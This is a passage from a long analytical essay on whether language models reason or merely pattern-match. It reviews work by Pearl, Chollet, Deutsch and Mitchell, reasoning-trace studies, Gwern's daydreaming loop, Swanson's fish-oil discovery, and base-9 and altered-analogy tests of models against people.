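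Pearl applied this to AI in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), writing that nearly all machine learning worked purely statistically, without a model of causes, and that this put severe theoretical limits on it. Lake and three colleagues had made a related argument from psychology in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They said people learn by building causal models of the world, which they can then use to explain, imagine and plan. One of their examples was the Atari game Frostbite, where a neural network had trained on about 924 hours of play and the people it was compared with had about two. A person who understands the game can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, but a network trained only to maximise points can't.

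If Pearl is right, a system that has only seen which things go together should be unable to work out what a new action would do, or what would have happened otherwise. This is a claim about the system's outputs, and it is hard to dispute given its premise. But the premise is about information, not kinds of mind, so a person with only the vitamin figures would be equally unable to answer these questions. People can answer them because they can run experiments and bring assumptions about causes from elsewhere.

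Language models have other information too, because their training text includes many drug trials, repair manuals, accident reports and novels whose characters regret what they did. A model that has learned the results of a randomised trial has information from the middle rung, so Pearl's rule allows it to answer questions there. A model that can run software also intervenes itself when it changes a line of code to see what happens.

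This reply removes the theoretical barrier, but it doesn't show that language models reason well about causes. Someone who had memorised every published trial might still be unable to predict the result of the next one. Predicting the effect of an intervention that nobody has described takes something that works like a causal model, whether a programmer built it in or the network learned it from text. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models have one.

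### Learning from little experience

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor sign of intelligence. Developers can buy almost any amount of skill at a fixed task if they have enough training data or write enough rules by hand. So he proposed measuring how efficiently a system gains new skills. His definition has several parts:

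- **Skill-acquisition efficiency** is how much skill a system gains from what it starts with and what it is shown.
- **Scope** is the range of tasks on which we judge it. Chollet thinks that intelligence always relates to some scope, and that human intelligence covers a wide but limited one.
- **Priors** are what the system already has when it meets the task, whether from evolution or from a developer.
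- **Experience** is the relevant information that it picks up while learning.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how much of the solution the training examples leave open. It is low when the test closely resembles the practice.

Chollet turned this into a formula. Leaving out the weights for how valuable each task is and how likely each course of training is, a task that the system masters contributes

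GD / (P + E)

to its score, where GD is generalization difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. The score for the whole scope is an average over tasks. Suppose two students reach the same standard in Latin, one after a month and the other after two years. The quicker student counts as more intelligent, unless she already spoke Italian. Chollet defined the three quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that solve the task, which nobody can calculate in general, so in practice researchers have to rely on tests that approximate the idea.

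Chollet designed one himself, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how its first two versions work. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to find the hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, but all the rules use ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting, and same or different. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

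A pattern matcher that needs many examples should do badly here, and should improve mainly after practice on similar puzzles. But Chollet's argument is about how efficiently a system learns, which GD / (P + E) measures by degree, so it doesn't establish a difference in kind. A system that learned a tenth as efficiently as a person could still become as good at tax law if someone supplied enough cases. The inefficiency may not even matter much to an employer, because a company can train a model once and copy it, whereas every human lawyer has to go through law school.

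Inefficient learning limits what a system can do when the experience it needs isn't available. Nobody can supply a million examples of a disease that appeared last week, or of one company's unusual accounts. This seems to be the best reason to care about Chollet's measure, even for someone who cares only about results.

Language models are hard to score by this standard. A model that picks up a new rule from three examples in its context window looks very efficient, but it has also trained on trillions of tokens. Chollet's formula counts whatever part of that training is relevant to the task, as either priors or experience. It also counts whatever evolution gave people, and no one has a good way to measure that inheritance or the relevant training.

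### Inventing explanations

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations sets people apart. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that nobody derives theories from observations, because endlessly many theories fit any set of data. A new explanation starts as a guess, often about something no one has seen, and people then improve it through criticism and experiment. A good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains. The Greeks said that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld, but a different god with a different grievance would have explained winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be replaced so easily, because a tilt that gives Greece winter must give Australia summer at the same time.

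Deutsch applied this to AI in a 2012 essay, *Creative Blocks*. He had seen calendar years begin with 19 many thousands of times, but he wasn't surprised when one began with 20, because he knew how calendars work. Extending what he had seen would have given the wrong answer. A supporter of pattern matching could reply that a counter rolling over is also a pattern, though a more abstract one, and that Deutsch had seen it on car odometers. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how somebody invented counting.

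If Deutsch is right, a pattern matcher could apply known explanations to new cases, and even recombine them, but could never come up with a fundamentally new one that survived testing. This claim is about outputs, but it is hard to test because people can always argue over whether an idea is fundamentally new. Deutsch believes a computer could be creative, because the brain is a physical object and he holds that a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object. He thinks the missing piece is an understanding of how creativity works.

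Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make a similar case about language models. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may infer that it rained, then drop the idea on finding a sprinkler. Floridi and colleagues think that models can supply the guess but don't check it against reality. The guesses look reasoned because the models learned from text in which people reasoned. They point out that a model trained only on astrology would produce answers that are plausible to an astrologer.

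A person who had read nothing but astrology would do the same. The point about checking is stronger, but developers can connect a model to a proof checker or a laboratory. Floridi and colleagues respond that needing such help proves they are right. This seems too strict, since scientists also depend on instruments and on colleagues who tell them they are wrong. On Deutsch's account, a guess becomes knowledge by surviving criticism, whoever supplies it.

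Floridi and colleagues also treat written steps as an imitation of how people set out their reasoning. The theorems about transformers count against this, because they show that written steps extend what a network can compute, whether or not the steps resemble human reasoning.

A pattern matcher may therefore be able to guess and test. A model can produce thousands of guesses, and a checker can reject the bad ones. But this works only if the model produces good guesses often enough, and neither Deutsch nor his critics have a theory of how often to expect them.

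### What people and models write while they think

All four arguments rely on a picture of how people think. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, tried to compare that thinking directly with what models do. They collected reasoning traces, which for a model are the steps that it writes before answering, and for a person are a transcript of thinking aloud. They then looked in each trace for 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science:

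- four properties that sound reasoning should always have, such as consistency and building complex ideas from simpler ones
- five ways of managing one's own thinking, such as choosing a strategy or judging progress
- seven ways of organising knowledge, for example by cause, time or rank
- twelve operations, including checking a step, working backward from the goal, generalising and recognising a pattern

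The version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and 54 from people. Its main finding is that models fall back on rigid step-by-step reasoning on poorly defined problems, such as moral dilemmas and open-ended design tasks. Varied approaches and self-monitoring correlate more strongly with success on these problems than on others. The human traces contained more abstraction, while models tended to list surface details.

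In one example, a person and DeepSeek-R1 each had to explain why dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The person noted that the missing corners are the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour, and finished in 166 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 took 7,632 tokens and at one point wrongly claimed that colours alternate along the diagonal. But the puzzle is famous, and the person began with "So here's how we do it", so they may have been remembering the trick while the model was trying to work it out.

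A revised version of the paper, with a larger set of 1,346 human traces, no longer finds more abstraction in people. On a scale from 0 to 2, adjusted for length, models score 0.79 for abstraction and people score 0.49. Every element in the human traces also appears in the models', and 25 of the 28 are more common in models. The clearest exceptions are awareness of the situation and awareness of one's own abilities, which are more common in people. But self-awareness isn't always a sign of good thinking, since it was more common in people's wrong answers, where they sometimes remarked that they were bad at this kind of problem.

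People and models still differ in how they control their reasoning. On poorly defined problems, people attend slightly more to their goals and the limits of their knowledge, while models attend to them less. Models also check their work much less when the answer can't be recomputed, as one would expect if, as Kargupta and colleagues suggest, they learned to check from training on problems with known answers. People's reasoning becomes noticeably less coherent when they are getting the answer wrong, but a model's stays almost as coherent as when it is right, so readers are less able to use coherence to judge whether a model's answer is correct.

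When prompted, models can carry out some of the reasoning steps they usually skip. Kargupta and colleagues identified the order of reasoning elements associated with correct answers for each type of problem. They had a language model turn it into written advice, then placed the advice before 50 problems of each type, half of which the model had originally answered correctly. Successful reasoning often started by picking out the relevant features of a problem, whereas models most often started straight on a solution. The advice raised the average score of the five most capable models from 59.0 to 64.3 percent, with the largest gain on dilemmas. The average for the five weakest models fell, although two of them improved. Another language model graded the answers and may have partly rewarded them for looking more organised. Still, if a paragraph of advice can produce the missing behaviour, the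 model probably had at least some of the capacity already.

This evidence doesn't directly show how people or models think. People leave practised steps unsaid when they think aloud, so their traces understate how much they do. A model's written steps may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Similarly, a chess network can find the winning move internally and still play another. As a better test, Kargupta and colleagues propose changing the result of a step in which the model checks its work and seeing whether the answer changes too. The models tested were also open ones of modest size, well behind the best systems of late 2026.

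### Compression, search and pattern matching

Case and Danger take a position between the two camps. They divide intelligence into three parts, one of which is pattern matching. Understanding is compression: a system understands data when it has found a short description that generates the data. Problem solving is a search through possible answers. Intuition is pattern matching, and it guides the search.

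They tested this with AlexNot, a program for ARC puzzles that contains no neural network. For each puzzle, it tries small programs that might turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. It keeps the ones that give the shortest accurate description and varies them to make new ones, somewhat as evolution does. Hand-written pattern matchers, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search. A person can read every step of the result.

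AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles in ARC's second version, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger say that this matches the top three scores in the 2025 contest at less than one five-thousandth of the cost. The comparison is loose, because the contest used puzzles that entrants couldn't see. When they combined AlexNot with the neural program that won in 2025, the pair scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, higher than either alone. So the two must solve partly different puzzles, which is good evidence that each lacks something the other has.

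Thirteen percent is still far below what people manage. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic programs, and their result is mostly relevant to Chollet's argument. AlexNot reached its score with no training on internet text, though its hand-written pattern matchers gave it strong priors. A second version of the program rediscovered equations in physics, biology and business from sparse and noisy measurements. Deutsch would probably not count these as explanations, since an equation can fit the data without explaining why it holds.

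The three jobs don't necessarily require three separate components. Small language models that ran out of room to memorise began to learn general patterns, which is a kind of compression. Chess networks trained only to rate moves show signs of looking ahead. If one network can do all three jobs, critics could be wrong about what neural networks lack even if Case and Danger are right about what intelligence requires.

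### A critic reconsiders

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has long been sceptical about claims of human-like AI. Around 2021 she said AI systems seemed unable to apply their skills to anything outside their training. Her example was a program that played an Atari game superbly but had to start again if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a conversation from July 2026, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked whether this was still true.

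Mitchell replied that the Atari program had learned only one game, whereas language models train on so much that in some sense they don't have to transfer anything. She no longer knew how to apply the idea of transfer to them, especially in mathematics. She "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could get this far. Strogatz described an AI solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős that joined two areas of mathematics in a new way, and Mitchell agreed that this was creative. But it reminded her of an early program by Douglas Lenat that produced hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and left a person to find the interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new system had tried and how it recognised the right one.

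Mitchell still believes that models learn and reason very differently from people, and she calls them an alien kind of intelligence. She also warns that a system can perform well without being competent, like a student who has memorised a solution and can't do a slightly different problem. So she has largely given up a claim about what AI can't do but kept one about how it works. The evidence seems to support that choice, but the claim she kept is harder to establish because, as she said herself, nobody can yet see well enough inside these models to know how they found the proof.

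## The case that a large memory can make up for weak connections

Mitchell asked how many wrong paths an AI system had tried before it found the right one. People who think a large memory can make up for weak connections might not mind if the number is high. They can accept that a model is worse than a person at noticing when two things it knows are relevant to each other, and still expect it to find more connections because it knows much more.

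Much of this debate goes back to Patel's question about why models had made no discoveries. He asked Dario Amodei, whose company makes Claude, in the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Amodei said he didn't really have an answer. He thought models already showed ordinary creativity, such as writing a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, but weren't yet skilled enough to put together what they knew. He expected their knowledge to help most in biology, because he thought discoveries there depend on knowing many things, while physics depends more on thinking hard and coming up with a formula. So in Amodei's view, knowledge can replace some skill, to a degree that depends on the field.

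Patel also asked the public. According to Noah Carl in the magazine *Aporia*, the most popular reply came from Eric Michaud, a graduate student at MIT. Michaud suggested that training may not produce the algorithms behind higher thinking, because they may not be the best way to predict the next token of human text. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, blames the software around the model, because nobody had designed that software to draw out new ideas. The blogger at Marginal Revolution had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but was less sure by February 2025.

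Others questioned the premise. Carl replied to Patel with a study in which AI and business students proposed new products, and AI produced 35 of the 40 best ideas. He later called his answer "smart-ass", since Patel was clearly asking about science. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thought models might well contain insights that no text states, because predicting text makes them combine scattered hints into a picture of the world. His co-author Cole Wyeth predicted that models had produced none.

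If the connections exist but nobody has asked for them, a larger memory and a longer search should turn up more of them. If Michaud is right, though, extra facts may go unused. AI systems have made discoveries since then, most clearly in mathematics, but we can't tell from those discoveries how much the systems' memory contributed.

### Searching stored ideas in the background

Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, proposes a way to do the asking automatically. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, starts from the experience of having a thought arrive from nowhere: a pun, a retort that comes hours too late, or occasionally a very good idea. Brains stay busy when their owners are doing nothing in particular, and Gwern guesses that they are trying out combinations of memories and passing only the interesting ones to consciousness. A language model does nothing between questions. Gwern's "day-dreaming loop"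 would give it something similar:

1. A program picks two stored ideas at random.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious. The prompt suggests several kinds, such as an analogy, a shared problem in different fields, or a contradiction.
3. A second model, acting as critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with something else.

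The last step lets a search over pairs reach larger combinations. The loop can find an idea that needs three facts if at least one of the three possible pairs is interesting enough to keep. It will miss combinations in which no pair looks promising on its own. Gwern thinks those may be too rare to worry about.

The proposal assumes that judging an idea is easier than inventing one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. It also needs a lot of computing. Gwern guesses that the background search could cost up to 20 times as much as the work users request, and doubts that many would pay for it. Even that much computing wouldn't cover every pair of facts. A store of a million facts contains 500 billion pairs, and using a thousand tokens on each would take 500 trillion tokens, more than 30 times the training text of the Llama model that Morris and colleagues mention. The loop could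 try only a sample, and narrowing the sample to related ideas might exclude the distant pairs that Gwern suspects matter most.

The critic's reliability is a bigger worry than the cost. A loop that tries millions of pairs and keeps the highest-scoring ones will collect good ideas along with bad ones that the critic overrates. Gwern calls the process "dangerously self-adversarial" and wonders whether something more reliable should review the results before they enter the store. If bad ideas get in, later rounds will build on them.

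### Fish oil and Raynaud's

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, did something similar in the 1980s. He was interested in what he called undiscovered public knowledge. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains the phrase as meaning that two groups of researchers may each publish half of an answer and never read each other's work.

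Swanson's best-known case concerns Raynaud's, a condition that cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, which presents a later tool for this kind of search, describes how he made the connection. Swanson searched the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. He then searched for articles that discussed those features of blood but didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Fish oil might therefore help Raynaud's patients, an idea nobody had proposed in print until Swanson published it in 1986.

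In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah then gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil and measured how long their fingers could be in the cold before an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease, five of the 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack when tested at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit.

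Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took an early report of the trial as support for his method. That seems fair, although the trial was small. He later made other links the same way, including one between magnesium and migraine. In each case the inference is short, and the hard part was bringing the two articles together. A system that had absorbed both literatures would already have them together, which makes Swanson's work the best precedent for the argument from memory.

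The precedent is less encouraging for automatic search. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, built a network from 12.9 million medical records, linking any two of 112,805 terms that appeared in the same title or abstract. He then ranked the terms that shared links with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared links and 1,512th by a measure designed to favour more specific links. Magnesium came 166th and 458th on the equivalent lists for migraine. Ranking by shared links put words such as "blood" and "females" near the top, because common words are linked to nearly everything.

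The ranking still put fish oil in about the top one percent of terms, but someone would have had to look through a thousand other candidates first. Wren concludes that unnoticed links are extremely abundant and that the difficulty is deciding which are worth examining. He also found that hardly anyone had followed up the fish-oil idea in the 15 years after the trial. Three of the five papers on the subject were about searching the literature.

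Wren's network recorded only that two terms appeared together, but Swanson's argument depended on Raynaud's patients having viscous blood and fish oil making blood less viscous. If fish oil had made blood more viscous, the network would have looked the same. A language model can identify the direction of an effect in a text, and *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) uses models in this way, to extract relations from abstracts and discard unpromising pairs.

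It is also unclear how much of Swanson's find came from searching. *EpiphaNet* describes him as working outward from Raynaud's until he reached fish oil. Wren says Swanson's method needed both topics at the start, and software then looked for what connected them. If Wren is right, Swanson already suspected fish oil and chose the pair on a hunch, whereas Gwern's loop would leave that choice to chance.

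### What a large memory contains

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, even though a brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has at most about a trillion. He thought this might mean that models have a better learning algorithm than brains.

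The comparison is rough, because a connection in the brain isn't equivalent to a number in a network, and brains use many of their connections to see, move and keep the body alive. Models are also trained on far more text than any person could read, so knowing more doesn't show that they learn better from the same material. Still, Hinton's figures suggest that models store a lot of knowledge in few connections. He concludes that to do this, a network has to find what different things have in common. His example is asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It replied that both involve chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy.

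If Hinton is right, compressing a large memory into a small space should make a model better at connecting ideas, so there would be less need to trade one for the other. Morris and colleagues' finding that small models begin to generalise once they run out of capacity to memorise partly supports him. But in the compost example, Hinton gave GPT-4 the pair to compare, a compost heap and a bomb, and GPT-4 had to say what they shared. That is easier than noticing, unprompted, that the two are worth comparing.

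Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, explains less flatteringly why memory helps. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), he, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans argued that a model, like print and libraries, is best understood as a way to get at what other people have worked out. Someone who asks a model for help draws on a stored tradition that includes methods and standard arguments as well as facts.

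A large memory would explain how a weak reasoner could do a lot of skilled work. Most problems that reach a lawyer or an engineer resemble ones that somebody has already solved and written up. A model that can find the write-up doesn't need to connect the ideas itself, because the author already did. It may also find a solution in a field that the person asking has never heard of. But a memory of past work can't supply a connection that nobody has made. Nobody had connected the articles on fish oil with those on Raynaud's, so there was no write-up to find.

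### A simple model of the trade

Some arithmetic shows how far memory might go toward making up for weak connections. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a person stores a certain number of facts and a model stores *k* times as many. The number of possible sets of *d* facts grows roughly as the *d*th power of the number stored, so the model holds about *k*ᵈ times as many sets. Joining *d* facts in a chain takes *d* − 1 links. If the model notices each link with *r* times the person's probability, it completes any given chain with *r*ᵈ⁻¹ times the person's probability. Its finds, as a multiple of the person's, are therefore

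*k*ᵈ × *r*ᵈ⁻¹

Take *k* = 1,000, a round number somewhat above Hinton's "hundreds". The model then matches the person when *r* has these values:

| Facts to join | Break-even value of *r* |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | about 1 in 5,600 |
| 11 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| very many | approaching 1 in 1,000 |

For pairs, a model could be nearly a million times worse than a person at detecting each link and still find more. The weakness matters more in longer chains because it applies at every link. The formula can be rewritten as *k* × (*kr*)ᵈ⁻¹, so each added fact increases the model's lead if *kr* is above 1 and reduces it if *kr* is below 1. For example, if *k* is 1,000 and *r* is 1 in 10,000, then *kr* is 0.1. The model finds 100 times as many pairs as the person, ten times as many sets of three, the same number of sets of four, and a tenth as many sets of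 five.

This makes the argument from memory testable. A system with a huge memory and weak connections should be best at short links between distant subjects, as in Swanson's case, and worst at long original arguments. Models have since written long proofs, which suggests that *r* is no longer small in mathematics. Laboratory tests of whether models can combine two facts they learned separately give more direct evidence about *r*.

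The arithmetic rests on two assumptions that favor the model. The first is that the number of useful sets of facts grows as fast as the number of all sets. It may not, because the facts a model knows and a person doesn't are often obscure. The second is that every set is tried. Gwern's loop can make only a limited number of tries, so the expected number of finds is the number of tries, times the share of pairs that are useful, times the chance of noticing a useful one. The size of the memory isn't in that product. A larger memory would help only by supplying better pairs to try, and random sampling doesn't look for better pairs.

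The result also depends on whom the model is compared with. An experienced kidney specialist may know most of what is worth knowing about kidneys, including things nobody has written down. For questions about kidneys, *k* could then be close to 1, and the formula becomes *r*ᵈ⁻¹. A model half as likely as the specialist to notice each link would find half as many pairs and a sixteenth as many chains of five facts. The model would do better on questions that span specialties, where the kidney specialist knows half of the answer and an immunologist knows the other half.

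### The cost of false leads

Counting finds also leaves out everything that looks like a find and isn't. Let *u* be the share of pairs that are useful, *q* the chance of noticing a useful pair, and *f* the chance of mistaking a useless pair for a useful one. Among the links that the system proposes, the share that are good is

*qu* / (*qu* + *f*(1 − *u*))

Suppose that one pair in a million is useful, and that the system proposes half of the useful pairs and 1 percent of the rest. About one proposal in 20,000 will then be good. The formula doesn't include *k*, so a larger memory adds good and bad proposals in the same proportion, or in a worse one if the extra facts are obscure and *u* falls.

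Noticing more of the useful pairs doesn't help much either, because even if a system caught every one, only about one in 10,000 of its proposals would be good. Cutting false alarms helps far more. If *f* fell from 1 percent to one in a million, a third of the proposals would be good. So a skilled person's ability to dismiss a bad idea immediately may be worth more than the ability to come up with a good one, and a large memory can't replace it.

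A system with a large memory can make up for weak connections by producing many proposals, if there is a cheap and reliable way to check them. If a computer can test each proposal for a cent, checking 20,000 to find a good one costs $200. If an expert has to spend an hour on each, it takes about ten working years. If each one needs a clinical trial, nobody will check them all. The argument from memory is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming, where software can do the checking, and weakest in medicine, the field Patel's example comes from.

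Gwern's critic is meant to make checking easy everywhere. Suppose it passes half the good proposals and one bad proposal in a thousand. About one in 40 of the proposals that pass would then be good, and an expert could check that many. But this assumes the critic makes different mistakes from the model that proposed the idea. If both are language models with similar training, they may well accept the same faulty arguments.

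### A test of memory and control

Two groups of researchers have compared models with people in ways that bear on whether a large memory can make up for weak connections. De Langis and colleagues, whose digit and card-sorting results showed that a large working memory can coexist with poor control, also ran a wider set of psychological tests. They tested six open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using up to 30 wordings of the instructions because small changes in wording can change a model's score.

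In one memory test, people judge whether sums are right while trying to remember a series of numbers. Models recalled 92 to 99 percent of the numbers, while people typically recall about 53 percent. In a similar test with sentences and words, models scored 66 to 98 percent, compared with about 48 percent for people. Models did not outscore people on a test that shows letters one at a time and asks whether each matches the one shown two letters earlier. The best model scored 89 percent, and people score about 91 percent. This test requires constantly updating what is in memory, which seems to be harder for models than holding a lot of information.

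Models did much worse on the tests of control. When they had to identify the middle letter in a row and the letters around it pointed to the wrong answer, they were right 40 to 60 percent of the time, which is about chance. People are right 93 to 96 percent of the time. Having the models write out their reasoning largely fixed the problem.

It did much less for flexibility. The card-sorting test has 102 cards and three possible rules (sort by number, colour or shape), and the rule changes every 10 to 15 cards. Given the same instructions as people, most models were right about 31 percent of the time, roughly the same as picking a rule at random. When healthy adults make a mistake, they are often still following the old rule. Models seldom made that mistake because they had seldom learned the old rule. The best reasoning model reached 53 percent, and only when the instructions explained a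 strategy. Reasoning models often failed to finish within 30,000 tokens, and some invented cards.

De Langis and colleagues conclude that models are held back by poor control rather than by working memory. For these models, a large memory didn't make up for poor control. But the larger model in each of the three main families also had the better card-sorting score when the prompt explained the strategy, so working memory and control may improve together as models grow. The tests also concern working memory, whereas the argument from memory is mostly about what a model has stored in its weights. The results are relevant to that argument only if choosing what to use from a full context window is similar to choosing what to recall.

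### A test of finding and matching analogies

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* comes closer to the ability in question because it tests whether people and models can tell which of two earlier stories helps with a new problem. In one story, a classic from psychology, a doctor destroys a tumour by aiming several weak beams at it from different directions. The other, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only from the cases that survived to be counted. We might hear from swimmers dolphins pushed toward shore, but never from those pushed out to sea.

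The researchers gave both stories to 199 students at a French business school, who had three minutes to read and summarise each. The students then had six minutes to work on one of two business problems. One, about supplying a factory, called for the doctor's approach of splitting something up and bringing it together at the target. The other, about staff training, called for spotting survivorship bias. Some students got a hint that one of the stories might help. Each of eight models did the same task 16 times per problem with the hint and 16 times without it, for a total of 512 trials.

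The researchers also asked which stories each test-taker had used, and calculated recall and precision from the answers. Recall is how often someone used a story when it was the right one. Precision is the share of the stories used that were right, which is the share of good proposals in the formula above. With a hint, students missed most of the useful analogies (a recall of 20 to 40 percent), but most of the stories they used were right (a precision of 70 to 75 percent). Models with a hint had a recall of about 100 percent, but many of them also listed stories that didn't fit among those they had used.

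The study recommends using models to gather analogies and people to choose among them. That fits the idea of a large memory with weak connections closely, but the models' high recall is less impressive than it seems. Each story was right for one of the two problems, so a model that reported using both stories every time would get perfect recall and 50 percent precision without telling them apart. Without the hint, the recall of every model but one was close to zero. Students did little better, recognising the doctor's story in 3 of 48 cases and the dolphin story in 13 of 59. The study's scoring is also hard to follow in places. It gives one small model 80 to 100 percent overall accuracy even though the model never made a correct match, when rejecting both stories every time should earn 50 percent in a design like this.

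There were also only two stories, both in the context window, so nobody had to search a large memory. The trials without a hint come closest to what Patel asked about, and in those, models showed almost no advantage in retrieval.

They did better at solving the problems. With a hint, the three reasoning models found the right approach in 60 to 100 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent of students on the factory problem and 37 percent on the training problem. Reasoning models' precision reached as high as 90 percent, above the students' average. GPT-5 graded the solutions by comparing them with the expected chain of causes, which may have favoured answers written the way models write. Even so, poor matching looks more like a weakness of the older models in the study than of language models in general, and all eight are now well out of date.

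The researchers also examined 82 cases in which a model given a hint had used the wrong story. Models without written reasoning often made the mistake of matching words, as when "targeted beams" in the doctor's story led to a proposal for "targeted training programs". Reasoning models more often got the structure wrong. Several of their answers recommended replacing the company's single training programme with a different one for each department, because the doctor had split one beam into many. The argument is coherent and the advice quite sensible, but it doesn't address the survivorship bias in the company's evidence. A manager could dismiss the match on "targeted" at a glance, but would have to go back to the evidence to see what was wrong with the other proposal.

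## Do models fail when familiar problems are altered?

A model that matches on words can still be right if the familiar answer happens to fit. Altered-problem tests rule this out by changing a problem the model can solve so that the remembered answer is wrong or no longer available. The model should then fail if it was recalling the answer, but do about as well as before if it was using a method that still applies.

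A model could have memorised that 27 + 64 is 91 in base 10, since there are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. In base 9, the columns stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones, so the same digits give a different answer. Seven plus four is eleven, which is one nine and two ones, so we write 2 and carry 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, which gives 102. Someone who understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten. A model that has memorised base-10 sums will answer 91, which isn't a valid number in base 9 because base 9 has no digit 9.

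Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a model's drop means little without a comparison. Suppose a model's accuracy goes from *M*₀ on the original problems to *M*₁ on the altered ones, and people's goes from *P*₀ to *P*₁. The evidence for recall is the extra drop:

(*M*₀ − *M*₁) − (*P*₀ − *P*₁)

If models and people both score 20 points lower on the altered problems, those problems are probably just harder. Researchers can make this comparison only if they test people too, and several of the best-known studies didn't.

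### Base 9 and rearranged chess pieces

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 on 11 altered tasks. Without writing out steps, GPT-4 got every two-digit sum right in base 10 but only 23.4 percent in base 9. When it wrote out steps, it got 98.2 percent right in base 10 and 38.6 percent in base 9. It mostly understood the instruction to use base 9, because it correctly gave the next number in that base about 90 percent of the time.

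Base 9 may be a little harder than base 10, but that can't explain the whole gap. Base 8 is no easier than base 9, yet GPT-4 got 82.3 percent of base 8 sums right when it answered at once. Base 8 is more common in text because programmers use it. However, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4 percent after it saw 16 worked examples, so it could carry out most of the method but didn't do so reliably without help.

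In the chess task, GPT-4 had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. Its accuracy fell from 87.8 percent to 53.6 percent, barely better than chance, when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. It could name the new starting squares every time, so it had the information it needed but failed to use it. The models with large working memories and poor control that de Langis and colleagues tested failed in a similar way.

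Wu and colleagues expected people to manage the altered tasks if they had enough time. That is plausible, but they didn't test people, so we don't know how much more the models' performance drops than people's would. Models that did well on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones too, so they concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

Later reasoning models handled some questions about altered conditions much better than others. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini and the open model QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a change, the middle rung of Pearl's ladder. They got fewer than half right on the top rung, where they first had to infer something unseen from what the program had done. These tasks differ from the 2023 ones, so the results don't show whether the gap in base 9 has closed.

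### Altered analogies, with people for comparison

If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become? Most people answer *ijkm*. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat students on most puzzles like this. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West report that GPT-3 did worse when the puzzles used an invented alphabet, while people's scores stayed high.

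Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended this work to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to other kinds of analogy. (Mitchell is the sceptic who has since reconsidered some of her claims.) They shuffled two to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested 263 people. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75 percent and did about as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one. GPT-4 averaged 45 percent, and its accuracy fell sharply as the alphabet changed.

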